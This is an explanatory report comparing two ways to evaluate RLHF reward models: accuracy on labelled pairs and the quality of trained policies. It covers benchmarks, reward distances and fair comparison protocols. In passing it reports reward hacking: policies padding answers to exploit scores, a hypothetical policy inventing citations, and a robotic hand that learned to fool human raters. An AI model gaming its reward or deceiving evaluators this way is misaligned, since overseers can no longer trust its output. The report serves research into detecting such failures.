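# Judging a reward model by its accuracy or by the policy it trains

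## Reward models, policies and two ways to test them

A reward model scores a response to a prompt, or picks the better of two responses. Developers of language models use it in place of human judgement because training needs far more judgements than people could supply. A second model, the policy, writes the responses, and training adjusts it so that its responses score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

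There are two ways to test a reward model. One is to take pairs of responses that people have compared and count how often the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. The other is to train a policy with the reward model and look at what the policy writes. The two tests can give conflicting results, and researchers have not settled which one to judge a reward model by.

### From comparisons to a score

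RLHF starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, explains that developers train the model further because qualities such as tone or safety seldom have one correct answer to imitate, and because people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. So the developer shows people a prompt with two or more responses and asks which is best. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, describes the resulting data as trios of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one.

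Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people in 75 countries. One person asked who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

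To turn choices like this into a score, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

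Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the two rewards are equal, the chance is one half; if they differ by 1.5, it is about 82 per cent. Training a reward model means finding the function $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising this loss over $N$ pairs:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big)$$

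Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.1 and the Zuma answer 0.6. The pair then adds about 0.20 to the sum. If the scores were reversed, it would add 1.70, and training would push much harder to correct them.

In practice $r$ is a language model. Developers take a pretrained model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole model on the pairs. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change it. A score of 2.1 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. The standard model also assumes that everyone who labels pairs shares one hidden reward. Liu and colleagues point out that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, so the "human preference" that a reward model imitates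 is a kind of average.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-n, involves no training. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. With $n = 16$, the policy would answer the South Africa question sixteen times and fifteen of the answers would be discarded.

Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone, but it does change which responses reach the user. Researchers measure that kind of change with the KL divergence, which compares a new distribution of responses $\pi$ with the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

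$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of $\pi$ from the starting policy is zero when the two distributions are the same, and it grows as $\pi$ favours responses the starting policy would rarely produce. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.8 for sixteen samples and about 5.9 for a thousand.

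Policy-gradient training goes further and changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make the high-scoring responses more probable. Then the cycle starts again with fresh responses from the adjusted policy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise, the RLHF objective, in essentially this form:

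$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$S$ is the set of training prompts and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. The first term is the average score, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, weighted by the coefficient $\beta$. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that can move anywhere may end up producing responses that score well only because of a flaw in the scoring. The penalty is optional, though, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their experiments.

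Several algorithms pursue this objective. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can move the policy. It also trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward, so a response counts as good only if its reward beats the estimate. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) don't use the extra network. Instead, they sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them. RLOO subtracts the average score of the other responses from each response's score, while GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and usually divides by the spread of the group's scores. In all of these algorithms, the reward model scores on-policy responses, meaning responses sampled from the current policy. These responses change during training, so by the end the reward model may be scoring text quite unlike the pairs it was trained on.

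Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a shortcut through the same mathematics. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solve that for $r$, and the difference in reward between two responses becomes a difference in how much more probable the policy has made each of them. Put the result into the Bradley-Terry model and the reward drops out, leaving a loss on the policy alone:

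$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In its original form, DPO needs preference pairs but no separate reward model. A reward model can still be used to label the pairs. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 responses to each prompt from the starting policy, used the highest-scoring one as the chosen response, and picked the rejected one from a random place in the ranking. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the lowest-scoring response as the rejected one. Training on these pairs takes less compute than reinforcement learning, which makes it an attractive way to test how a reward model affects a policy. However, the reward model labels a fixed batch of responses once and does not score those the policy writes later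 in training.

Learned reward models now share this work with automatic checks. For much of mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run the code against tests, and developers train directly on the outcome. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that uses both methods. After supervised fine-tuning, the stages for reasoning and coding use automatic checks. The next stage trains instruction following with a judge model, a language model prompted to grade responses against a rubric, or list of criteria. Three stages of training in tool use follow. The learned reward model is used last, to make open-ended answers more concise, helpful and harmless, since no program can check for those qualities. Chang and colleagues put it at the end because they regard its score as especially easy to game and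 want to limit how long the policy trains on it. They used an existing open reward model, and a team that does so needs some test to help it choose one.

### One pair, two tests

Go back to the South African pair, and take a finished reward model that has never seen its label. For the direct test, the tester runs both answers through the model. If the Ramaphosa answer gets 2.1 and the Zuma answer 0.6, the order matches the person's choice and the pair counts as correct. The share of correct pairs over a whole test set is the reward model's accuracy, and tossing a coin would give 50 per cent. Razin and colleagues define it for a prompt $x$ as

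$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y)-r(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

and then average over prompts. $r_G$ is the reward that lies behind the labels, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two signs agree and 0 otherwise. The size of the gap plays no part: scores of 0.61 and 0.60 would have done as well as 2.1 and 0.6, although the spread of the scores turns out to matter for training.

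The source of the test pairs, $D$, tends to get too little attention. Benchmarks collect responses from a range of models, as PRISM did with Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4. During policy training, the reward model scores only the policy's own responses to the training prompts. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may mislead when these two kinds of response differ a lot.

In the indirect test, the tester trains a starting policy against the reward model on thousands of prompts, then asks the trained policy who the president of South Africa is. The policy writes a new answer, and the test uses neither of the two earlier ones. Nobody has labelled the new answer, so somebody has to judge it, perhaps by comparing it with the starting policy's answer or with one from a policy trained in the same way on a rival reward model. The reward model's result comes from judgements like this over many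 prompts.

The two tests could give different results. GPT-4's answer has the right name in it, but it is also longer and more cautious than its rival. A reward model that scored only length and caution would get this pair right, so checking it against the label would not reveal the flaw. Training might well reveal it, because the policy would drift towards long and cautious answers whoever they named as president. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, list headers, bullet lists and length among the features that earn high scores without better quality, and note that developers who edit a reward model normally learn whether the edit worked only after a training run. A reward model could also misjudge benchmark pairs of a kind that the policy never writes, and still train the policy well.

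### Gold reward, proxy reward and the gap between them

In this report, the gold reward is whatever standard a study uses to judge the final policy. Other names for it in the literature include ground truth reward, golden reward and true utility. The proxy reward is the score from the reward model that the policy was trained against. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) describes it as a surrogate for a fixed but unknown human reward.

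Ideally the gold reward would come from people, but their time is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead. This model labels the pairs used to train smaller proxy models and scores the policies at the end. Other researchers have adopted this setup, which gives them as many gold judgements as they want. However, their experiments measure agreement with the gold model, and people might not agree with it.

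Policy regret is the gold reward lost by optimising the proxy instead of the gold reward itself. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it relative to the best policy within a given KL divergence of the start, which nobody can actually find, and so they estimate the loss by training a second policy on the gold reward with identical settings. If $J$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\hat\pi$ the one trained on the proxy and $\pi^*$ the one trained on the gold reward, they compute

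$$\frac{J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

A value of 0.6 means that the proxy produced 60 per cent of the improvement that the gold reward would have produced. Wen and colleagues call this measure the normalised drop ratio. The name is slightly confusing, because a higher ratio is better.

Overoptimisation is continued training that raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Any proxy score is the gold reward plus some error, so optimising for high scores also favours responses with large positive errors. Best-of-n has the same risk, since a larger $n$ gives more chances of sampling such a response.

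Accuracy on labelled pairs is quick to measure, but the trained policy is what people will eventually use. Which test is better depends partly on how well accuracy predicts the policy's quality, and partly on who can judge the answers. Anyone with a newspaper can check the answer to the question about South Africa. If the prompt had asked about a drug interaction or a point of tax law, few people could tell which answer was better. Both tests would need those few people, but their labels on a set of pairs can be reused for every later reward model, whereas each newly trained policy writes new answers that someone has to read.

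## The case for measuring the reward model directly

Reusable labels make the direct test cheap to repeat. The leaderboard in *RewardBench* covered more than 80 reward models at publication, and judging them by their policies would have taken a separate training run for each. Frick and colleagues regard the trained policy as the ultimate test, but they call a full run for every candidate prohibitively expensive. LMArena's accompanying blog post, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, puts the cost of such training at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

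*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers who judge a reward model by its policy have to pay for a new assessment whenever they change the reward model or the language model. With a fixed set of response pairs, a developer can change one thing in the reward model, run the test again and see the effect. The test also shows where a model is weak. On *RewardBench*, an open reward model called ArmoRM picked the right response in 96.9 per cent of ordinary chat pairs but only 76.8 per cent of the hard ones.

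### A bad reward or a bad training run

Even if training were free, judging a reward model by the policy it trains would have another problem. The result depends both on whether the reward matches what people want and on whether the algorithm managed to maximise it, so a good reward can look bad if the algorithm fails. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues first made this argument in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). They were writing about agents in simulated environments, where researchers usually tested a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching the policy act. The same problem applies to RLHF, where a badly chosen learning rate could ruin a policy trained on an excellent reward model.

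Testing a policy can also miss an error in the reward it was trained on. Gleave and colleagues imagine an agent that can reach three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Comparing the two rankings directly would have caught the mistake, because one of the three pairs is in the wrong order.

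Something similar happened in their maze experiment, in which an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. One method learned a reward and trained a policy at the same time. That policy earned an average return of −5.43, close to the −5.19 of a policy trained on the true reward. But a new policy trained from scratch on the same learned reward earned −27.3, so anyone who had checked only the original policy would have wrongly concluded that the reward was good.

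### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues proposed measuring how far a learned reward is from the true one, which avoids having to train a policy. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether they imply the same preferences. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large constant changes its values but not the preferences it implies, while a tiny reward and its negative have almost equal values but imply opposite preferences. A useful distance has to ignore only the differences that cannot affect the policy.

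Scale is one such difference. Potential shaping is a less obvious one. In these papers an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$, lands in state $s'$ and receives $R(s,a,s')$, and each later reward counts a little less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ per step. Now give every state a number $\Phi(s)$ and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to each reward. If $\Phi$ is higher near a door, the agent earns something for each step towards the door and pays for each step away. The reward looks very different, but along any path the additions mostly cancel:

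$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The first term on the right approaches zero as the path gets longer. The second depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. For a language model that writes one response and stops, shaping adds the same constant to the score of every response to a given prompt.

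Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes shaping by replacing each reward with a standardised version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. If shaping lowers $R(s,a,s')$ because $\Phi(s)$ is high, it lowers the average of $R(s,A,S')$ by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. The other terms remove the effects of $\Phi(s')$ and constants. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised rewards over transitions sampled from the coverage distribution $D$, so their scale doesn't matter. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exactly opposed ones. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that the random draws make EPIC query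 a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

The distance matters because it limits regret. Suppose $\pi_A^*$ is the best policy for the true reward $R_A$, $\pi_B^*$ is the best for the learned reward $R_B$, and $G_A$ is the return under $R_A$. For finitely many states and actions, Gleave and colleagues prove that

$$G_A(\pi_A^*) - G_A(\pi_B^*) \le \frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

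$\|R_A\|_2$ is the overall size of the true reward. $K$ measures coverage, because $D$ must give every transition at least $1/K$ of the probability that either policy gives it at any time. In the maze, with transitions from random movement, the two learned rewards closest to the true one were at distances of 0.036 and 0.069, and policies trained on them earned −5.47 and −5.57. Policies trained on two others, at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, earned −27.3 and −30.7. The distances also separated good rewards from bad ones in a second maze with the wall in a different place.

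Skalse and colleagues found two weaknesses in EPIC. First, when an action has several possible random outcomes, moving reward between them doesn't change any policy's expected return if the average reward stays the same, but EPIC treats the original and modified reward functions as different. Second, EPIC's bound scales with $\|R_A\|_2$, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same return. In that case, even the worst policy can satisfy the bound.

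Their alternative, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), is a family of distances with a common recipe. One way to do the standardising step is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ follows the environment's own probabilities and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the average return from $s$ under some fixed policy, which can simply act at random. This removes shaping and averages over chance outcomes. The next step divides the result by its size to remove scale, and the last measures how far apart the two results are. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are average returns under the two rewards, and $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then

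$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

for a constant $U$ that doesn't depend on the rewards. This covers any two policies, including the half-optimised ones that real training produces, and it states the loss as a share of what was at stake. Skalse and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form as well: at a large distance, there is always some pair of policies for which following the wrong reward is costly. EPIC has no such guarantee. On 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance built with the same norms.

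None of these experiments involved a language model, and the results are hard to apply to one. The tester needs the true reward, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest fitting a stand-in to a large set of human data. If the stand-in is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, a learned reward's distance from the truth is at most its distance from the stand-in plus $\epsilon$. The distance can also be hard to estimate. In a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, Skalse and colleagues' estimate of the distance between two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0, although the estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order. Ignoring scale is also a bigger problem in RLHF than in a maze, because with a KL penalty, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$ and so changes the trained policy.

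Accuracy is a rough, practical counterpart to these distances. Like them, it ignores scale and added constants, but it also ignores the size of every other difference and provides no bound on regret.

### Responses the test set hardly contains

Skalse and colleagues reject plain test sets because training moves the policy away from the responses used to measure accuracy. Fluri and colleagues make the same objection in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, where they argue that low error on the data distribution does not guarantee low regret.

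A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on test pairs and still train a bad policy. Suppose that one in a thousand of the starting policy's responses contains an invented citation, and that people like these responses least but the reward model scores them highest. Suppose also that it ranks all other responses correctly. If the test pairs come from the starting policy, about 0.2 per cent of them contain a response with an invented citation, so the reward model's accuracy is about 99.8 per cent. Best-of-16 sampling would return such a response for 1.6 per cent of prompts, and best-of-1,000 for 63 per cent. A policy trained to the optimum with no KL penalty would invent a citation in every response.

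The damage depends on how rare the misjudged responses are in the test data and how far training can move the policy towards them. The KL penalty limits this movement. If the reward model overrates the invented citations by $2\beta$ and scores all other responses alike, the best penalised policy produces them less than 1 per cent of the time. If it overrates them by $10\beta$, the policy produces them about 96 per cent of the time. Rare responses also weaken EPIC's bound, through its coverage factor $K$. If a policy always writes a response that has a probability of 0.001 under the test distribution, $K$ is at least 1,000, which makes the guarantee at least a thousand times weaker than with perfect coverage.

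Gleave and colleagues deliberately built such a case with their "Mirage" reward, which equals the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the maze wall, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. Measured on an agent moving at random, its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017, lower than for any of the learned rewards, yet the policy trained on it earned −30.4. When they mixed random movement with an expert's, the agent often got round the wall and then strayed, and the distance rose to 0.397. They reply that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy, gives information only about the transitions it visits, and that the remedy is to cover a broad range of transitions.

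Errors in a reward model are harder to find by testing it directly than by training a policy on it. Training tends to find the responses that the reward model scores too highly, whereas the designer of a test set must guess which ones those are. A designer can check nearly all of a maze, but nobody can check every possible response to a prompt. The realistic course is to test on responses like those that training will produce, and to keep the policy from moving far beyond them.

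### How the test sets are built

Before *RewardBench*, developers tested reward models on pairs held back from human preference data, where annotators disagree so often that accuracy peaks at 60 to 70 per cent. To avoid this problem, *RewardBench* uses pairs with a definite reason for the label, such as working code against the same code with a bug. Some of the hardest pairs set a plain answer to the question asked against a polished answer to a slightly different one.

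One subset of the easy pairs matches responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, so a reward model could score well just by recognising the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* (2024) instead uses the same model to write both responses in a pair, and adds versions of each in other styles.

Frick and colleagues object that deliberately inserted errors don't resemble the mistakes a policy makes during training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), takes prompts from five existing tests with checkable answers. One model writes 32 responses to a prompt, and a program marks each right or wrong. They generally drop prompts where fewer than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the responses are right, partly because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer after nonsensical reasoning. They plot how often the response the reward model scores highest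 among $k$ is correct, for $k$ from 1 to 32. They say picking from 32 shifts the distribution of responses about as far as PPO does, so the curve can reveal overoptimisation. On a set of programming problems, the curves of many reward models turn down as $k$ grows.

The other half of PPE is votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models. The organisers can collect new votes at any time, which keeps the test current and limits leaks into training data. The two halves reveal different faults. PPE includes a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which, judging by its name, favours longer responses. It agreed with 59.8 per cent of the votes on hard prompts, compared with 66.6 per cent for the best dedicated reward model. On the checkable answers it averaged 46 per cent, which is worse than chance.

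Comparing pairs is also easier than best-of-n selection, where a single overrated response can spoil the result. Zhou and colleagues therefore added lists with one winner and at least two losers, and a reward model gets credit only if it ranks the winner above every loser. GPT-4o, used as a judge model, was right on 81.5 per cent of their helpfulness pairs and 63.9 per cent of the lists. They also spread the prompts over 49 scenarios, since people may want a summary to be short but not a story. The labels are a weak point because they come from GPT-4's grades, and human annotators agreed with them on 75 per cent of a sample of helpfulness pairs and 78 per cent of harmlessness pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.8 per cent on the helpfulness pairs, higher than the human agreement rate, so the highest scores may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4.

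*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four. Guessing scores 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent when there are two responses, which leaves more room to tell models apart. Leading models from the first version scored at least 20 points lower on this one. Most of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Earlier benchmarks often took prompts from the tests that developers later use on the policy, and that overlap could make a reward model's accuracy look more predictive of the policy's performance than it is.

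They also added a test of ties. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and there is no reason to score red much higher than green. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong should exceed the spread among the right answers. Ordinary accuracy checks only the order, so it would accept scores of 5.0 for red, 1.0 for green and 0.8 for brown, even though a policy trained on them would learn to favor red over green far more strongly than it learned to avoid brown.

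| Test set | Task for the reward model | Source of the labels | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench* | Prefer the better of two responses | Known errors and earlier ratings, with human checks | 2,985 pairs |
| PPE, votes (Frick and colleagues) | Prefer the response the user chose | Chatbot Arena users | 16,038 pairs |
| PPE, checkable answers (Frick and colleagues) | Pick a correct response from up to 32 by one model | Programs | 2,555 prompts |
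| RMB (Zhou and colleagues) | Prefer the better of two, or put a winner above every loser | GPT-4 grades | Over 18,000 pairs, plus lists |
| RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) | Find the one right response in four; handle ties | Programs, judge models, majority votes and manual checks | About 1,870 prompts |

PPE's checkable answers do the most to address the objection about coverage, because a developer can test the reward model on fresh samples from the policy they are about to train. Marking those samples is cheap only when a program can do it. For questions about drug interactions, the developer would have to pay a pharmacist to label each new batch, which would remove much of the saving over judging the trained policy.

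## The case for judging the trained policy, and how it is done

A developer who has to hire a pharmacist for every new batch of responses could instead train the policy and ask the pharmacist to review its answers. That review would be closer to what the developer wants to know, since users see only what the policy writes.

Training can also expose errors that are rare in a test set, as the example of the invented citations showed. In a real case reported by Gao and colleagues, some optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In ordinary data the longer answer may well be better, so a reward model that favours length can do well on held-out pairs. That preference fails only for answers longer than almost any seen before training.

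Training can even change the policy's answers to kinds of prompts that the reward model never scored. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia used a reward model with 72 billion parameters to train a policy with 8 billion, on prompts that included no mathematics or programming. The policy's score on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, rose from 56.7 to 67.3 per cent, apparently because its answers became less wordy and repetitive. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions such as word limits, fell from 66.3 to 45.5 per cent. The reward model's 95 per cent accuracy on *RewardBench* would not have helped anyone predict either change.

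The objection in the previous section was that a good reward can look bad when the algorithm fails to maximise it. This matters a great deal to a researcher who studies rewards, but less to a developer with one algorithm and one budget, who has little use for a reward model that would have worked under some other setup.

### Four reward models, one policy

Wang and colleagues also compared four reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, all built from the same family of language models. They used each to train the same policy, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, with the same recipe. The four reward models scored 92.0, 93.2, 93.6 and 95.2 per cent respectively on *RewardBench*.

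The largest reward model produced the best policy on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended prompts on which a judge model compares answers. The score of the policy trained with the smallest reward model dropped substantially once the scoring adjusted for style, because the policy had been earning reward by writing longer answers, as the training curves showed. Response length stayed much more stable with the largest reward model. The policies differed by about 3 points on a mathematics test and by less than 1 point on programming.

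Wang and colleagues conclude from their wider experience that reward models with low *RewardBench* scores usually train poor policies, but the one with the highest score doesn't necessarily train the best. They suspect that differences between scores above 90 per cent mean little, and that a reward model's vulnerability to tricks such as padding matters more. A developer who saw only the scores of 92.0 and 95.2 would know that the larger model was more accurate, but not that the smaller one would train the policy to ramble.

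### Running a fair comparison

Suppose a developer wants to choose between reward models A and B by training a policy with each. Both runs should start from the same policy and use the same prompts, sampling settings and training budget.

The choice of prompts can make a large difference to the trained policy. Chang and colleagues tried several prompt sets with one reward model. When they used unfiltered HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the policy became noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. With HelpSteer3, another public set, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning declined. They eventually used HH-RLHF with the empty and broken responses removed, and scores on the benchmarks they monitored then changed by at most 1.3 points. If A and B had used different prompts, the prompts alone could explain why one policy was better.

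Training both policies for the same number of steps is reasonable, but they may improve at different rates. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) normally trained for 3,000 steps of PPO, but doubled this for their largest reward models because the policy improved more slowly. The developer should save checkpoints throughout both runs to avoid mistaking a slow start for a bad reward model.

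The developer should next tune the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ separately for each reward model, because the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the scores. Coste and colleagues did this for each method they compared. Other settings matter too. When Wang and colleagues trained with their 7-billion-parameter reward model and a small KL penalty, the best checkpoint before training collapsed was at step 350. They then averaged the loss within each response, so that long responses no longer counted for more, and squeezed the rewards into the range from −1 to 1. With these changes, the best checkpoint was at step 950, and the Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8. They also tested the changes with their 72-billion-parameter reward model on a different policy, and it did just as well without them.

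A single recipe can therefore favour one reward model over another. All four reward models in the size comparison shared a recipe, so some of the largest one's advantage may have come from the settings. A and B should get the same number of tuning runs, and each should then use the settings that suit it.

The developer also needs several runs with different random seeds, since two runs with the same reward model produce different policies. If win rates typically vary by 1.5 points from seed to seed, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a two-point lead for A would be weak evidence. Reward model training is also random. Coste and colleagues used three PPO seeds for their main comparison and averaged their single-reward-model results over five copies trained with different seeds.

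Every run produces many checkpoints, and the developer should decide in advance how to choose the one to evaluate. Picking whichever does best on the final test overstates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. It is better to take the last checkpoint within the budget, or to choose on one set of prompts and report the result on another. Chang and colleagues measured the reward on held-out prompts every five steps, using the same reward model that was training the policy, and released the checkpoint from step 29. This kind of score can show whether the improvement carries over to new prompts, but it may keep rising during overoptimisation, so the developer should choose the checkpoint with a different measure.

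The two policies may also have moved different distances from the start. Suppose A's policy ends up 10 nats away and B's 40, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. B's policy has had much more opportunity to exploit its reward model, so the developer should also compare A's final policy with B's checkpoint at 10 nats. KL divergence is only a rough guide, since a policy that replaced "however" with "but" everywhere would move away from the start without getting better or worse. If B's policy is still improving at 40 nats, that counts in B's favour, but a comparison at 10 nats would miss it. Plotting quality against KL divergence for the whole of each run shows both how the policies compare at the same distance and whether they are still improving.

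The judge that compares the final answers must not also have supplied the reward, or it will favor the errors it should detect. Chang and colleagues trained against an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and used a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge the results. Length and style need attention both during training and in the final comparison. Chang and colleagues lowered the reward for overlong responses during training, though only when the reward was positive. A developer comparing A and B should apply the same length penalty to both or none at all, report the average length of the answers, and adjust the final scores for style.

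### People, benchmarks and judge models

In a blind human comparison, a person sees a prompt and two answers in random order, without knowing which policy wrote which, and picks the better one. This is the most direct measure of what users like, but it takes a lot of people. With 500 comparisons, a win rate near one half has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, and reducing that to 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons. Coste and colleagues put the usual agreement between annotators at only 60 to 75 per cent. To get enough annotators, Frick and colleagues asked users of Chatbot Arena to vote on policies trained with different reward models.

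Human judges can also make the same mistake as the reward model and prefer an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

Task benchmarks avoid this problem where a program can check the answer. They also show whether training has damaged an ability that the reward model wasn't meant to affect, as IFEval did for Nvidia's policy. But they cover only what a program can check, and some are small. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a popular test for reasoning models, has 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The 3-point difference that Wang and colleagues found between their largest and smallest reward models on the 2025 test is less than one problem. Repeating each problem many times makes the score steadier, but the test still has only 30 problems.

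For open-ended answers, developers mostly use a win rate from a judge model, which compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Chang and colleagues used Arena-Hard v2, where the opponent was GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. RLHF raised their policy's win rate from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on hard prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing. When a policy already beats the opponent nine times in ten, a better one can't score much higher. To choose between A and B, it makes more sense to have the judge compare their policies directly.

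Judge models have biases of their own, and a liking for long, heavily formatted answers is among the easier ones to adjust for. Style control adds the difference in style between two answers to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\cdot(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the quality of the two policies, $s_A$ and $s_B$ record features such as the length of each answer and the number of headings, and the fitted weights $\gamma$ measure how much those features affect the judge. The adjusted ranking uses only the $\theta$ values. This can overcorrect for length, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information.

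Adjusting for style can change which policy looks best. While tuning the run with their smallest reward model, Wang and colleagues found that squeezing the rewards into a fixed range raised the ordinary Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the style-controlled score from 46.6 to 45.8. These differences are small, and runs with more seeds might show whether they are due to chance.

### Gold-reward curves

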